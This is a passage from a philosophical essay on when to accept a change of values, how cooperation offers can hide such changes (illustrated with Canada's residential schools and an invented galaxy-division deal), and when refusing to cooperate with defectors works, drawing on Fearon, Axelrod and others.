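It is reasonable to give a future self some weight. A young woman who finds saving dull still shouldn't leave herself penniless at seventy. But a rule that averages the scores of present and future selves is easy to exploit if scores have no upper limit. Suppose Jones now scores loud music at 20, and the future Jones gets only 5 percent of the weight. A hypnotist who could make the future Jones score it at 1,000 would still win, because the weighted average would be 69. If scores were capped at 100, the average would be at most 24 and Jones would refuse.

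Jones could also give less weight to a future self who has little in common with the present Jones. That would protect Jones from the hypnotist, but the present Jones would then be deciding how much that future self's opinion counts, which comes close to judging by present values.

### Will values drift anyway?

The American economist Robin Hanson has a different objection to refusal. According to Carlsmith, Hanson answers people who fear that machines with alien values will take over the future by arguing that future humans' values will by default differ greatly from ours too. If so, people who turn down a conversion to protect their values may only be delaying the loss.

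Value drift weakens the case for refusing. Humans score X at 1 by assuming that human civilisation will keep caring about what they care about. If they expect drift to halve X's value to them, it scores 0.5, and a hybrid that reliably preserved 0.7 of what they value would be better. People who expect a lot of drift therefore have a reason to consider a settlement that guarantees part of what they want, though it would also bind descendants who might have wanted something else.

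Carlsmith describes where the fear of value drift leads if taken to its extreme, though he doesn't hold the resulting view and doubts several of the assumptions behind it. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so that a future that kept everything we care about except our dislike of boredom might consist of one perfect experience repeated forever. If any small difference in values is this dangerous once someone shapes the whole universe to fit their own, then your neighbour is a threat, as a machine with different values would be. Your future self is a threat too, because reading a book or falling in love can change your values, so you could trust only the person you are at this moment.

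Almost nobody wants to freeze their values, and a theory that required this would be hard to believe. But expecting one's values to change is no reason to accept a particular change, just as expecting to die eventually is no reason to die tonight. Gradual drift also differs from replacement because it happens through many arguments, experiences and private decisions, some of which correct mistakes. Its outcome is uncertain, and no single party chooses it.

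### Is refusal just attachment to the familiar?

People tend to prefer what they already have, and they may mistake this habit for a considered objection. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They ask anyone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. If the person says yes, they should explain why the present amount happens to be the best one. If they can't, they probably have status quo bias, an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs.

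Their main example is intelligence, but the test works just as well for embarrassment. If the Super Happies propose to halve human embarrassment and we object, we should ask whether we would like twice as much. Most of us wouldn't, and it would be surprising if evolution had given us exactly the right amount.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test. In it, a chemical in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's intelligence, but gene therapy can permanently raise it by the same amount. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. If we wouldn't damage our brains to return to the original level, we have a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good even without the chemical.

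Bostrom and Ord allow that people can have good answers to the reversal test, such as the burdens or risks of the transition. Omohundro's argument provides another answer when the change affects a person's goals. Any large change to Gandhi's opposition to killing would probably be bad by his present values, and this isn't a coincidence that he needs to explain. But the Babyeaters could give the same answer about eating their children. This answer explains why an actor resists a change of goals without showing that the goals are worth keeping. The reversal test therefore has most force against traits such as embarrassment or a low mood, which people have but don't particularly value.

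Philosophers have tested how much familiarity affects choices about perfect lives. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He expected readers to refuse to use it and took this to show that people want more than pleasant experiences.

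The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine that a stranger at the door tells them they have been in such a machine all along because of a mistake, and that they can stay connected or return to reality. He varied what the stranger tells them about their real life.

| Real life outside the machine | Would stay connected | Would return to reality |
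|---|---|---|
| No description | 46% | 54% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Not at all like life so far | 59% | 41% |

De Brigard concluded that many people who reject Nozick's machine are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. If people cared mainly about contact with reality, few would have chosen to stay in a simulation when told that their real life was that of a rich artist.

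Dan Weijers tried to remove that attachment in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014). When he gave people a version of Nozick's original choice, 84 percent refused the machine. Some gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a worry that the machine might fail. In another version, a stranger has unknowingly spent half his recent life in a machine and half in reality, and must now choose one permanently. When asked which would be best for the stranger himself, 55 percent chose the machine.

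The rise from 16 to 55 percent may not be due only to the changed status quo, because Weijers also had people choose for a stranger instead of themselves. They may take fewer risks with their own lives or care less about a stranger's contact with reality. Even in this version, 45 percent preferred reality. The machine also doesn't change people's values. A woman inside it still wants real friends and wrongly believes that she has them, whereas after a conversion she might no longer want friends at all. These studies give reason to distrust quick refusals, but they don't measure what people would think of a change in values once they had got used to the idea.

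Attachment to what exists may not be a bias. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) argued that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing that exists even when we could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. A curator who loved a museum's paintings wouldn't burn a good one to bring a slightly better one into existence. On this view, someone who treats a painting, a college or a person as a container for value, to be swapped whenever a fuller one is available, misunderstands what it is to value that particular thing.

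Cohen's argument gives people a respectable answer to the reversal test. They can grant that a species with less embarrassment would be no worse than ours and still want to keep the people, friendships and jokes that our embarrassment has shaped. The argument also gives the Super Happies a reason to leave an existing civilisation alone, even if they could replace it with a better one.

But Cohen defended preserving only things that are valuable, and he was a lifelong socialist who did not want to preserve injustice. He also thought that a large enough gain can outweigh the reason to keep an existing thing. The Babyeaters would say that their tradition is valuable and humans would deny it, so they would again be arguing about values.

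### Power over later generations

People who accept a conversion also decide what later generations will want. The British writer C. S. Lewis warned about this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), arguing that what we call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. In his view, a generation that can shape its descendants through breeding and psychology makes them weaker, because they must live with its choices. Lewis imagined a last group of planners, the Conditioners, who could make all later people value whatever the planners pleased.

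Lewis contrasted the Conditioners with older teachers, who passed on moral standards that they were themselves bound by. He compared the older teachers to grown birds teaching young birds to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers. The Conditioners would regard the Tao, his name for the moral outlook he found in all the great traditions, as just another thing to manufacture, so they couldn't use it to decide what to manufacture. They would instead follow whatever impulses they happened to have from heredity or digestion. Lewis concluded that humanity's final victory over nature would leave humanity under nature's control.

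In *On the abolition of man* (2024), Carlsmith shares Lewis's worry about tyranny over the future, but not his belief that only an objective Tao can prevent it. Someone who thinks human values are a product of nature can still care about love and fairness, and can refuse to brainwash people for that reason. Carlsmith also argues that shaping the values of later generations need not be tyranny, since parents can't help influencing what their children care about and most parents are not tyrants.

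Carlsmith's criticism seems right, and the Super Happies raise a further problem for Lewis. They are dangerous even though they act from a sincere morality and apply it to themselves, unlike the Conditioners, who have no standards left. Believing in objective morality wouldn't make them safer and might make them more confident. Lewis's point about power doesn't depend on the Tao. If one group can rewrite what all later people want, those people can't usefully complain, because the same group has decided what they will complain about.

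### What separates persuasion from conversion?

If people shouldn't freeze their values or let others rewrite them at will, they need a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. One difference is whether the change depends on reasons. Colburn borrows an example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and believe they want it for its taste. Colburn argues that they haven't decided this for themselves, because the frames can explain their desire only while they don't know about them. If they learn about the trick, they may disown the desire or find their own reasons for keeping it.

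To judge whether a new value is acceptable, we should ask whether the method that produced it could have failed. An argument has to satisfy the standards a person already has, and a bad argument may not, whereas hypnosis works equally well for good and bad conclusions. It isn't enough that the value survives when the person learns where it came from, because a value produced by a thorough conversion would easily survive too. If someone told the hypnotised Jones about the hypnotist, Jones wouldn't care and would go on enjoying the music.

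Consent also matters, though less than it first appears. A couple who decide to have a child accept that parenthood may change what they care about, but nobody chooses their new values for them. In a conversion, the proposer chooses the new values, so consent means little unless the proposer describes them openly and leaves the person a tolerable way to refuse. Even then, an adult can consent only for herself, and the Super Happies wanted to alter everyone.

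A slow change gives people time to notice it and object. But everyone may approve each step and still arrive somewhere nobody would have accepted at the start. If each step replaces 5 percent of what a society values, less than 8 percent of the original values will remain after fifty steps. People would need to compare each proposal with their original values as well as with last year's.

The best protection is probably a trial that ends by itself. Suppose the hypnosis wears off after a month. Jones would then have the old tastes back, remember how the loud evenings felt, and could decide whether to make the change permanent. This removes much of the ignorance that worries Paul, and it leaves the decision to the person who stands to lose something. A promise that Jones could reverse the hypnosis would give far less protection, because the converted Jones would never want to. The Super Happies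 could have altered a few human volunteers, changed them back and let them report to everyone else. Memories can mislead, and some changes may be impossible to undo, but a proposer who could offer such a trial and refuses is asking people to rely on approval that the change itself would create.

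## How can a cooperation proposal hide a change of values?

The Super Happies announced that they meant to change people, so people could object. A proposer who expects that objection has a reason to present the change as an ordinary trade, or to hide it in the details of a merger. The proposer may also be sincere and fail to see what effect the terms will have. Seven mechanisms can turn an apparent trade or merger into a conversion, and each leaves a sign that the other party can look for before agreeing.

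### Words, concessions and fallbacks

The simplest way for a proposal to hide a change of values is to use a word that means different things to each side. In *Three Worlds Collide*, the Super Happies' negotiator begins by telling humans that they prefer pleasure to its absence, truth to lies and peace to violence. She then names her species after "the highest values we share". Most people do have these preferences, other things being equal, but the list leaves out exceptions, such as that someone may want to grieve at a funeral. The Ship's Confessor later warns Akon that the aliens aren't asking the same question as humans, even if the translator renders one of their words as "should".

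The word "flourishing" can cause the same problem. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) explicitly defines it as the expected value of the future if humanity survives, and deliberately leaves open what is valuable. A humanist and a hedonist could therefore both sign a treaty to maximise flourishing, the first expecting human civilisation (X) and the second expecting minds that feel only bliss (Y). Whoever interprets the treaty later would decide which of them was right. Before signing, each side should rank some concrete futures, such as X, Y and the hybrid Z. It is a warning sign if a proposer will discuss the word but not specific cases.

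A proposer can make a one-sided deal look even by conceding something it doesn't mind losing. Suppose a small animal shelter that never puts down a healthy dog is discussing a merger with a large shelter that does. The large shelter offers to give up its name and asks the small one to give up its no-kill rule. Both appear to be making a sacrifice. But if the large shelter was going to change its name anyway, only the small one is sacrificing anything, and what it gives up is its reason for existing.

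Easy concessions can make good trades. Paul's vegetarian diet did, because he gave up little and Victoria valued it. A proposal is suspect when the proposer uses an easy concession to claim a major one in return. The small shelter can test for this by offering to let the large one keep its name if the rule stays. If the large shelter cares about the name, it should at least be tempted. It also helps to ask which concessions the proposer has left out. The Super Happies, for example, didn't offer to change their own empathy.

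A proposer can also make the disagreement point look worse than it is, so that worse terms seem acceptable. Humans with a 50 percent chance of winning a fight should refuse an offer worth 0.3 to them, but they will accept it if the pleasure side convinces them that their chance is only 20 percent. Sutton's claim that succession by machines is inevitable would have this effect on anyone who believed it, whether or not he intended it. Two signs of this tactic are that all the evidence about the disagreement point comes from the proposer, and that the deadline exists only because the proposer set it.

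### Why bargainers exaggerate

Parties also have a reason to overstate their preferences. If the Super Happies had exaggerated how much human pain hurt them, they could have demanded larger changes in humans.

The same temptation arises with any planner who adds up scores. With equal weights, Z scores 1.5, while X and Y score 1 each. Suppose the planner settles ties in favour of X. If humans falsely report that Z is worth 0 to them instead of 0.7, Z's total falls to 0.8 and X wins the tie with Y. Humans then get 1 instead of 0.7, and the pleasure side gets nothing.

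A better formula can't entirely remove the temptation to lie. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that turn people's reported rankings into one definite choice. If at least three outcomes can win and people may hold any ranking, then under every rule except a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't imply that lying usually helps, or that a liar will know when it does.

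Bargaining over a price has a similar flaw. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know only what an object is worth to themselves. If the ranges of possible valuations overlap, then without outside money no procedure can make honesty the best strategy for both, leave neither expecting to lose, and bring about every sale that would benefit both.

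Suppose each valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Both sides name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, a seller who values the object at 40 asks for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48, so they miss a sale worth 20 to them together. They trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25, which means they miss about 44 percent of mutually beneficial sales and about 16 percent of the possible gain. No other procedure does better on average. To secure every worthwhile sale, an outsider would have to pay about 17 per negotiation, as much as the whole expected gain.

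McKelvey and Page (2000) extended this result in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*. They found that when each side privately knows how much it stands to gain or lose, even the most efficient procedure can favour leaving things as they are.

Decent people also exaggerate when they bargain, so exaggeration is poor evidence of bad faith. Myerson and Satterthwaite also describe some exceptions to their result. Honest bargaining can succeed when each side has only a few possible valuations. Other economists had designed a procedure that also works without a subsidy, but someone who already knows their own valuation may expect to lose by taking part. Two groups might therefore do better to choose a procedure before either knows how much it will value a deal.

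Asking people what they want is not enough either. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows that, in a simple model of a dispute, a side that hears an announcement the speaker loses nothing by making will make the same demand whatever the announcement is. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate threats against Serbia. He meant it, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed little. A claim is more convincing if making it required a sacrifice that a bluffer would not have made. If a party says that other people's sadness torments it, others can ask what it has already given up to relieve sadness elsewhere. If it has given up nothing, they have reason to doubt such an enormous claim.

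### Steps, power and children

Small steps are hardest to resist when refusing one would end the whole agreement. Suppose humans lose 2 points at each step, judged by their original values, and the agreement is worth 5 points. Refusing looks worse than accepting every time, yet after twenty steps humans have given up 40 points to keep something worth 5. An agreement that describes the first step but not the last should make them suspicious. They can ask for a limit on the total change, measured from the day they sign.

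Some terms remove the proposer's need to keep its promises later, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. In a two-period example, humans and the pleasure side have 100 units of resources to divide each period. Humans would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war in the first period, but peace would let the pleasure side grow until it had an 80 percent chance of winning in the second. Each side would lose 10 units in a war, and the winner would take everything from then on.

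If humans fight at once, they expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, and the pleasure side expects 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Both would do better under a promise to divide each period's resources 80 to 20. But in the second period, humans would expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from a war. The pleasure side could then demand 90, and humans would have to give in.

| | Humans' total | Pleasure side's total |
|---|---|---|
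| War in the first period | 150 | 30 |
| Both keep the 80–20 promise | 160 | 40 |
| The pleasure side breaks the promise in the second period | 90 | 110 |
| Humans get everything in the first period and 10 in the second | 110 | 90 |

Humans who foresee this will fight, even if the pleasure side offers them the whole of the first period. With these costs, peace is possible only if the pleasure side's chance of winning rises no higher than 40 percent. Fearon stresses that the two sides can end up fighting even if neither misunderstands the other's motives. The pleasure side may sincerely intend to share when it makes the promise, but its incentives will change once it is strong.

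The danger is greatest when the two sides are negotiating over a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they couldn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to make a believable promise may have contributed to a war both sides wanted to avoid. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the common cause in such cases is a large and rapid shift in power.

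Humans can spot the problem by asking what would happen if the agreement collapsed the day after signing, and what would happen if it collapsed ten years later. If the later collapse would leave them far worse off than the earlier one, they are relying on goodwill. Fearon notes that a rising side can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength. Handing over contested territory in small pieces can also help, if either side can stop and still defend what it has left.

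The last mechanism changes the values of later generations and leaves the signatories' own values alone. Adults can truthfully say that nobody has changed their minds, while schools, courts or broadcasters lead children to want something else. If one adult in forty dies each year and is replaced by a graduate with the new values, half the adults will hold those values after twenty years. A majority could then end the old arrangements by an ordinary vote. The warning signs are that the proposer appoints the teachers, and that parents can't inspect the lessons or withdraw their children.

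### The schools promised in Canada's treaties

Several of these mechanisms worked together in western Canada. *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015), by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, is the fullest account. It draws on more than 6,000 witnesses, most of them former residential school pupils.

In 1870 Canada acquired a vast territory from the Hudson's Bay Company and wanted to fill it with settlers. Fighting the First Nations who lived there would have been ruinously expensive. The United States was spending $20 million a year on its Indian Wars, more than Canada's entire budget of $19 million. Starting in 1871, the Canadian government instead negotiated the first Numbered Treaties, under which First Nations gave up land in return for reserves, yearly payments and help with farming.

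In treaty talks with the government, First Nations wanted relief during famines and epidemics, and training that would let them control their own future. Ahtahkakoop, a Cree chief, said his people could learn the ways of living that had made the white man strong. The treaties' terms on education varied, but they promised schools on the reserves or teachers. In 1876 the treaty commissioner Alexander Morris told the Cree that his promises would last "as long as the sun shines and yonder river flows". Neither First Nations nor the government proposed residential schools during the talks.

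The two sides meant different things by education. First Nations saw it as a way to gain skills while remaining distinct peoples. Federal law was already designed to absorb them into the rest of the population, and under the Indian Act of 1876 a man could lose his legal status as an Indian by graduating from university.

In many places the government then failed to provide the schools it had promised on reserves, which left residential schools as the only option for parents who wanted an education for their children.

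In 1883 the government decided to open three large industrial schools. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald told Parliament that a child who went to school on a reserve would be "simply a savage who can read and write". He wanted to remove children from their parents' influence as much as possible. Another official, Andsell Macrae, pointed out that tribes were unlikely to cause serious trouble while the government had complete control of their children. The schools therefore increased the government's power over the adults as well.

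School attendance became compulsory gradually. In 1884 the three schools had only 27 pupils between them. By 1892 the department required parents to sign a form that made the principal their child's guardian. The Department of Justice advised that the form gave nobody the right to seize a runaway against the parents' will, but officials continued to enforce attendance rules that had no basis in law. From 1894 an official could send a child to a residential school after judging the parents unfit or unwilling to provide an education. In 1920 Parliament allowed the government to compel any First Nations child to attend.

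The same amendment let the government take away people's Indian status against their will. By then, only 250 people had given it up voluntarily, not counting women who lost it by marrying. Duncan Campbell Scott, the senior official in charge, said the aim was to continue until every Indian in Canada had been "absorbed into the body politic".

Residential school never became compulsory for everyone, and in 1944–45 about 31 percent of school-aged Aboriginal children attended one. At least 150,000 children attended the schools over more than a century. The schools were poor and dangerous. In 1937 the government paid $180 a year for each pupil, while the Manitoba School for Boys spent $550. The Tyee (2025) reports that when the medical officer Peter Bryce criticised official complacency about tuberculosis, the death rate in the schools was 20 times that of the general population. Ricochet's *Truth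 and Reconciliation* reports 3,200 deaths from disease, malnutrition and attempts to escape.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada called the policy cultural genocide, meaning the destruction of the structures and practices that allow a group to continue as a group. It also concluded that the policy had failed, because Aboriginal peoples refused to surrender their identity. The settlement of lawsuits by former pupils had created the Commission.

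Reading the treaties more carefully would probably not have prevented this. Many parents understood the schools well enough to keep their children away. In 1957 the principal of one school in Saskatchewan explained that he could never allow a student council, because "in so far as the Indian understands the department's policy, he is against it". First Nations had the most leverage in the 1870s, when war would have cost Canada more than it could afford. They gave up land early in return for promises that the government would keep or break later, when First Nations had much less power to object. The case is also harsher than a disguised bargain, since the Commission found that the negotiations themselves had often involved fraud and coercion.

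### Half of all the galaxies

Imagine a hedonist party and the rest of humanity have equal chances of winning control of 100 galaxies. The hedonists offer to take only 50. In return, they ask for "mild" changes in education, so that human children learn to appreciate happiness. They promise to leave every adult's values alone.

| Mechanism | In this offer | What humans should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Lessons will promote "happiness" | Is a pupil who wants to grieve for a friend doing well or badly? |
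| Costless concessions | The hedonists "give up" 50 galaxies | How many did they expect to get anyway? |
| A worse-looking fallback | They say that a war would destroy nearly everything | Has anyone else made an estimate? |
| Overstated preferences | They say that sad children cause them unbearable distress | What have they already paid to help sad children? |
| Small steps | A committee will revise the syllabus every five years | How far may all the revisions go together? |
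| A shift in power | Hedonist colleges will train all the teachers | Could humans still staff their schools if they cancelled the deal? |
| Children and institutions | Adults keep their values | May parents see the lessons and withdraw a child? |

The easiest concession to miss is one that takes nothing from the side making it. At even odds, the hedonists could expect 50 galaxies from a fight that destroyed nothing. An equal division gives them the same 50, so they give up the chance of winning all 100 but none of what they expected to win. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, each side could expect only 45 from fighting, and an equal division would leave each 5 better off. The change in education is a further concession that only humans make.

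Suppose children take after their parents, except that in each generation the lessons win over one in ten of those who would otherwise have kept human values. After seven generations, fewer than half the people in the human galaxies would hold those values, and the majority could vote to join the hedonists. If it did, humans who value only galaxies that keep human values would have nothing left. By their present values, an offer of 50 galaxies is better than the 45 they expect from fighting only if the chance of such an outcome is below 10 percent.

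Humans can reply by accepting the division but striking out the clause on education. Both sides would still gain 5 galaxies compared with a war. If the hedonists refuse, that is some evidence that the schools were what they wanted most, though they may also be bluffing or privately think they would win a war.

### The cost of suspecting every offer

Each of the seven signs can also appear in an honest offer. Good trades consist largely of concessions that matter little to the side making them, people who distrust each other often start with small steps, and any lasting settlement will affect what children learn. A party that refuses every offer showing one of these signs will refuse many that would have helped it.

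Russia made an error of this kind before its war with Japan in 1904. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have settled. Fearon attributes Russia's refusal largely to its belief that Japan was too weak to attack. Japanese commanders thought they had an even chance of winning if they struck at once, but they couldn't prove it without revealing their plans. Russia lost a war it could have avoided by making concessions.

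Whether a party should accept, inspect or refuse offers depends partly on how much a hidden change of values would harm it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 percent of offers are honest and the party would gain 10 from each, while 30 percent hide a change and it would lose 20 from each. Accepting every offer gains 1 on average, and refusing every offer gains nothing. An inspection that catches 80 percent of the bad offers and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones raises the average to 5.1, before subtracting the effort of inspecting. But if the hidden change is permanent and the loss is 200, the party loses 5.7 on average even with inspection, so refusing every offer is better. Removing the irreversible clause is better still if the proposer agrees, because the party can then accept the rest.

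Inspectors can settle many of the questions in the table. They can count galaxies, read a syllabus, check whether parents can actually withdraw their children, and watch for preparations to seize power. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that if rivals could fully observe each other's military investments, the threat of attack would deter those investments. The argument applies to a build-up that one side chooses and the other can still stop. It is less useful when the agreement itself transfers the power, or when one side has more children.

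An inspector couldn't answer some other questions. Nobody can observe what the hedonists would have done without the deal, which is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust. Even perfect knowledge of their present intentions wouldn't show whether they will want to keep the promise in fifty years, because the commitment problem arises even between parties who know everything about each other. Interviews with contented graduates would be little evidence of whether the lessons had been good for them, since the lessons were meant to make them content. Humans who can't answer these questions can still accept the galaxies and insist on running their own schools.

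## When does refusing to cooperate with defectors work?

Suppose humans accept the 50 galaxies, keep control of their schools, and later catch the hedonists secretly adding lessons to the curriculum. Humans could then stop keeping their side of the bargain. That would usually leave both sides worse off, so it makes sense only if it protects humans from further losses or if the prospect of it deters the hedonists from cheating.

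### Who counts as a defector?

Whether someone is a defector depends on what they do. A machine that wants only paperclips but keeps every promise hasn't defected against anyone, even if its ideal universe is bleak. The Super Happies defect when they set out to alter the Babyeaters by force, although they mean well. The human crew also defects when it deceives the aliens in the "True Ending", though a defection can be justified.

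Refusing to cooperate can change another party's behaviour only if that party could have avoided the refusal by behaving differently. Refusal could get a paperclip-maker to stop cheating, but probably not to stop wanting paperclips. People who treat strange values as a kind of defection will turn down good trades, and those they refuse will learn that keeping their word gains them nothing. It is also a mistake to assume that kind people are cooperating, because that leaves no defence against a well-meaning conqueror.

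### A game without sympathy

Sympathy makes it hard to think clearly about when to refuse cooperation. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that the usual story about two prisoners misleads readers because it requires them to pretend they don't care about the other prisoner, which most people can't do. Someone who would hate to send an accomplice to prison for three years may prefer that both stay silent, in which case the choice isn't a prisoner's dilemma for them.

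Yudkowsky therefore proposes a different story. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with a machine from another dimension, which cares only about paperclips and wants the substance to make them in its own universe. The two sides have never met and never will again. Each has one chance to seize more of the substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of it.

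| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | No lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

If the machine cooperates, humans can save a billion more people by defecting than by cooperating. The machine would lose only two paperclips, which it wouldn't enjoy, and betrayal wouldn't hurt it. Most readers will want to defect without feeling guilty. But the machine cares as little about human lives as humans care about paperclips, and if both sides defect, only one billion people survive, instead of the two billion who would survive if both cooperated.

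A commenter who teaches game theory replied that textbooks already define payoffs to cover everything a player cares about, including other people. Yudkowsky answered that students don't absorb this until they see an example in which the numbers match their feelings. The booth scores already include the clubs' hostility.

The two sides in Yudkowsky's story have no affection for each other, so to cooperate, each needs some reason to think that its own cooperation will cause the other's, or at least be correlated with it.

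### The threat of never cooperating again

The most familiar reason that refusing to cooperate with defectors works is that the two sides will meet again. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls the temptation to defect while the other player cooperates T, the reward for mutual cooperation R, the punishment for mutual defection P, and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone S. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. R must also exceed the average of T and S, because otherwise the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. For the two clubs with rival booths, T is 20, R is 10, P is 7.5 and S is −2.5.

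Suppose the fair takes place every year. Each club helps with the common work until the other fails to, and then never helps again. Let w be the weight a club gives to next year's points compared with this year's. It reflects both the chance that there will be another fair and how much the club cares about it. If both clubs always help, each gets

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A club that defects this year gets T once and P every year after that:

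T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w).

Helping is at least as good as defecting if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the clubs, the threshold is (20 − 10)/(20 − 7.5) = 0.8. A club that defects gains 10 points once and then loses 2.5 points a year, so the later years must together count for at least four full years to offset the gain. With a weight of 0.8 they count for exactly four, because 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4.

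| Weight on next year | Always helping | Defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 87.5 |

The clubs' hostility raises the threshold. If they cared only about their own sign-ups, defecting would gain them 5 points once and lose them 5 a year after that, so a weight of 0.5 would be enough. If they subtracted a full point for each of the rival's sign-ups, the threshold would be 1, and no threat could make them cooperate. The more two sides dislike each other's success, the more they must care about the future for this threat to work.

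The threat must also be believable. Once both clubs expect no help, neither gains by helping alone, so each has a reason to keep refusing. But both lose 2.5 points a year while the refusal lasts, so both would be better off agreeing to help each other again. A club that expects its rival to agree after a year or two has much less to fear from defecting.

A known end date causes more trouble because nobody can punish a defection at the last fair. Both clubs therefore defect there, which leaves them nothing to lose by defecting at the fair before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier fair. Hofstadter describes a buyer and a dealer who leave bags for each other in a forest every month and never meet. If the buyer secretly learns that the dealer will die within a month or two, he is tempted to leave an empty bag, even after years of honest trade.

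### Axelrod's tournaments

Hofstadter points out that no strategy, including permanent refusal, is best against every opponent. Against someone who always defects, the best reply is to defect every time, while against someone who never forgives, it is to cooperate for as long as the game is likely to continue. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, therefore invited people to submit computer programs and had the programs play one another.

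For the first tournament, game theorists sent in fourteen programs, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Every pair played 200 rounds, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The winner was the shortest program, Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A similar program, Joss, was meant to improve on this by defecting after 10 percent of the other player's cooperative moves. When Joss did this to tit for tat, tit for tat defected in the next round, Joss defected in the round after that, and the two kept taking turns defecting. Joss's next unprovoked defection left both defecting for the rest of the match.

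Axelrod sent his analysis to everyone who entered the second tournament, which attracted 62 programs from six countries. Tit for tat won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs never defected first, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen. Tit for two tats, which waits for two defections before retaliating, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second, because some entrants had designed programs to exploit forgiving opponents.

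Tit for tat can only tie or narrowly lose a match, but it won overall because both players tended to do well in its matches. Anyone bargaining with a rival whose values they dislike could learn from this, since they can lose more than they gain by trying to finish ahead of the rival.

Axelrod also ran a simulation in which successful programs became more common over many generations. A program called Harrington, the only one in the top fifteen that defected first, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those programs disappeared, Harrington declined, and it was extinct by the thousandth generation.

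These results come from a setting that strongly favours cooperation. In the second tournament, each move had a 0.346 percent chance of being the last, so the next round had a weight of about 0.997. With Axelrod's payoffs, permanent refusal needs a weight of only (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 to deter defection.

Tit for tat was also somewhat lucky. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31 percent. Borufsen's program usually behaves much like tit for tat, but it has rules meant to break cycles of retaliation. Every 25 moves it checks whether the other player seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting, and defects if so. Knight and colleagues conclude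 that the original field especially favoured tit for tat, and that several lesser-known entries do well against a wider range of opponents or when players make mistakes.

Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, compared 195 strategies in 45,686 tournaments. In tournaments without mistakes, tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking. Researchers had trained most of the top-ranked programs against the same collection of strategies, so their success doesn't show how they would do against unfamiliar opponents.

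Glynatsi and Knight also describe a twentieth-anniversary tournament held in 2004. A team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that recognised one another and colluded to raise one member's score, and they took the top three places. A clique can evidently beat everyone else by favouring its own members, but that strategy is a poor model for actors who hope to cooperate with strangers.

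### Mistakes and forgiveness

So far we have assumed that both sides always do what they intend and see what the other has done. Suppose both clubs play tit for tat, and one year the Vi club means to help but its volunteers go to the wrong building. Emacs retaliates the next year, Vi retaliates the year after, and they continue taking turns. Each then averages (20 − 2.5)/2 = 8.75 points a year instead of 10. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both clubs defecting, with 7.5 points each a year.

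Permanent refusal is worse, because a single mistake ends cooperation forever. If each club accidentally fails to help at 1 percent of fairs, they have only about a 37 percent chance of getting through fifty fairs without a mistake.

Glynatsi and Knight attribute tit for tat's weakness in these conditions to its lack of generosity and contrition, either of which can stop the cycle of retaliation. A generous player sometimes ignores a defection. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation and goes back to cooperating.

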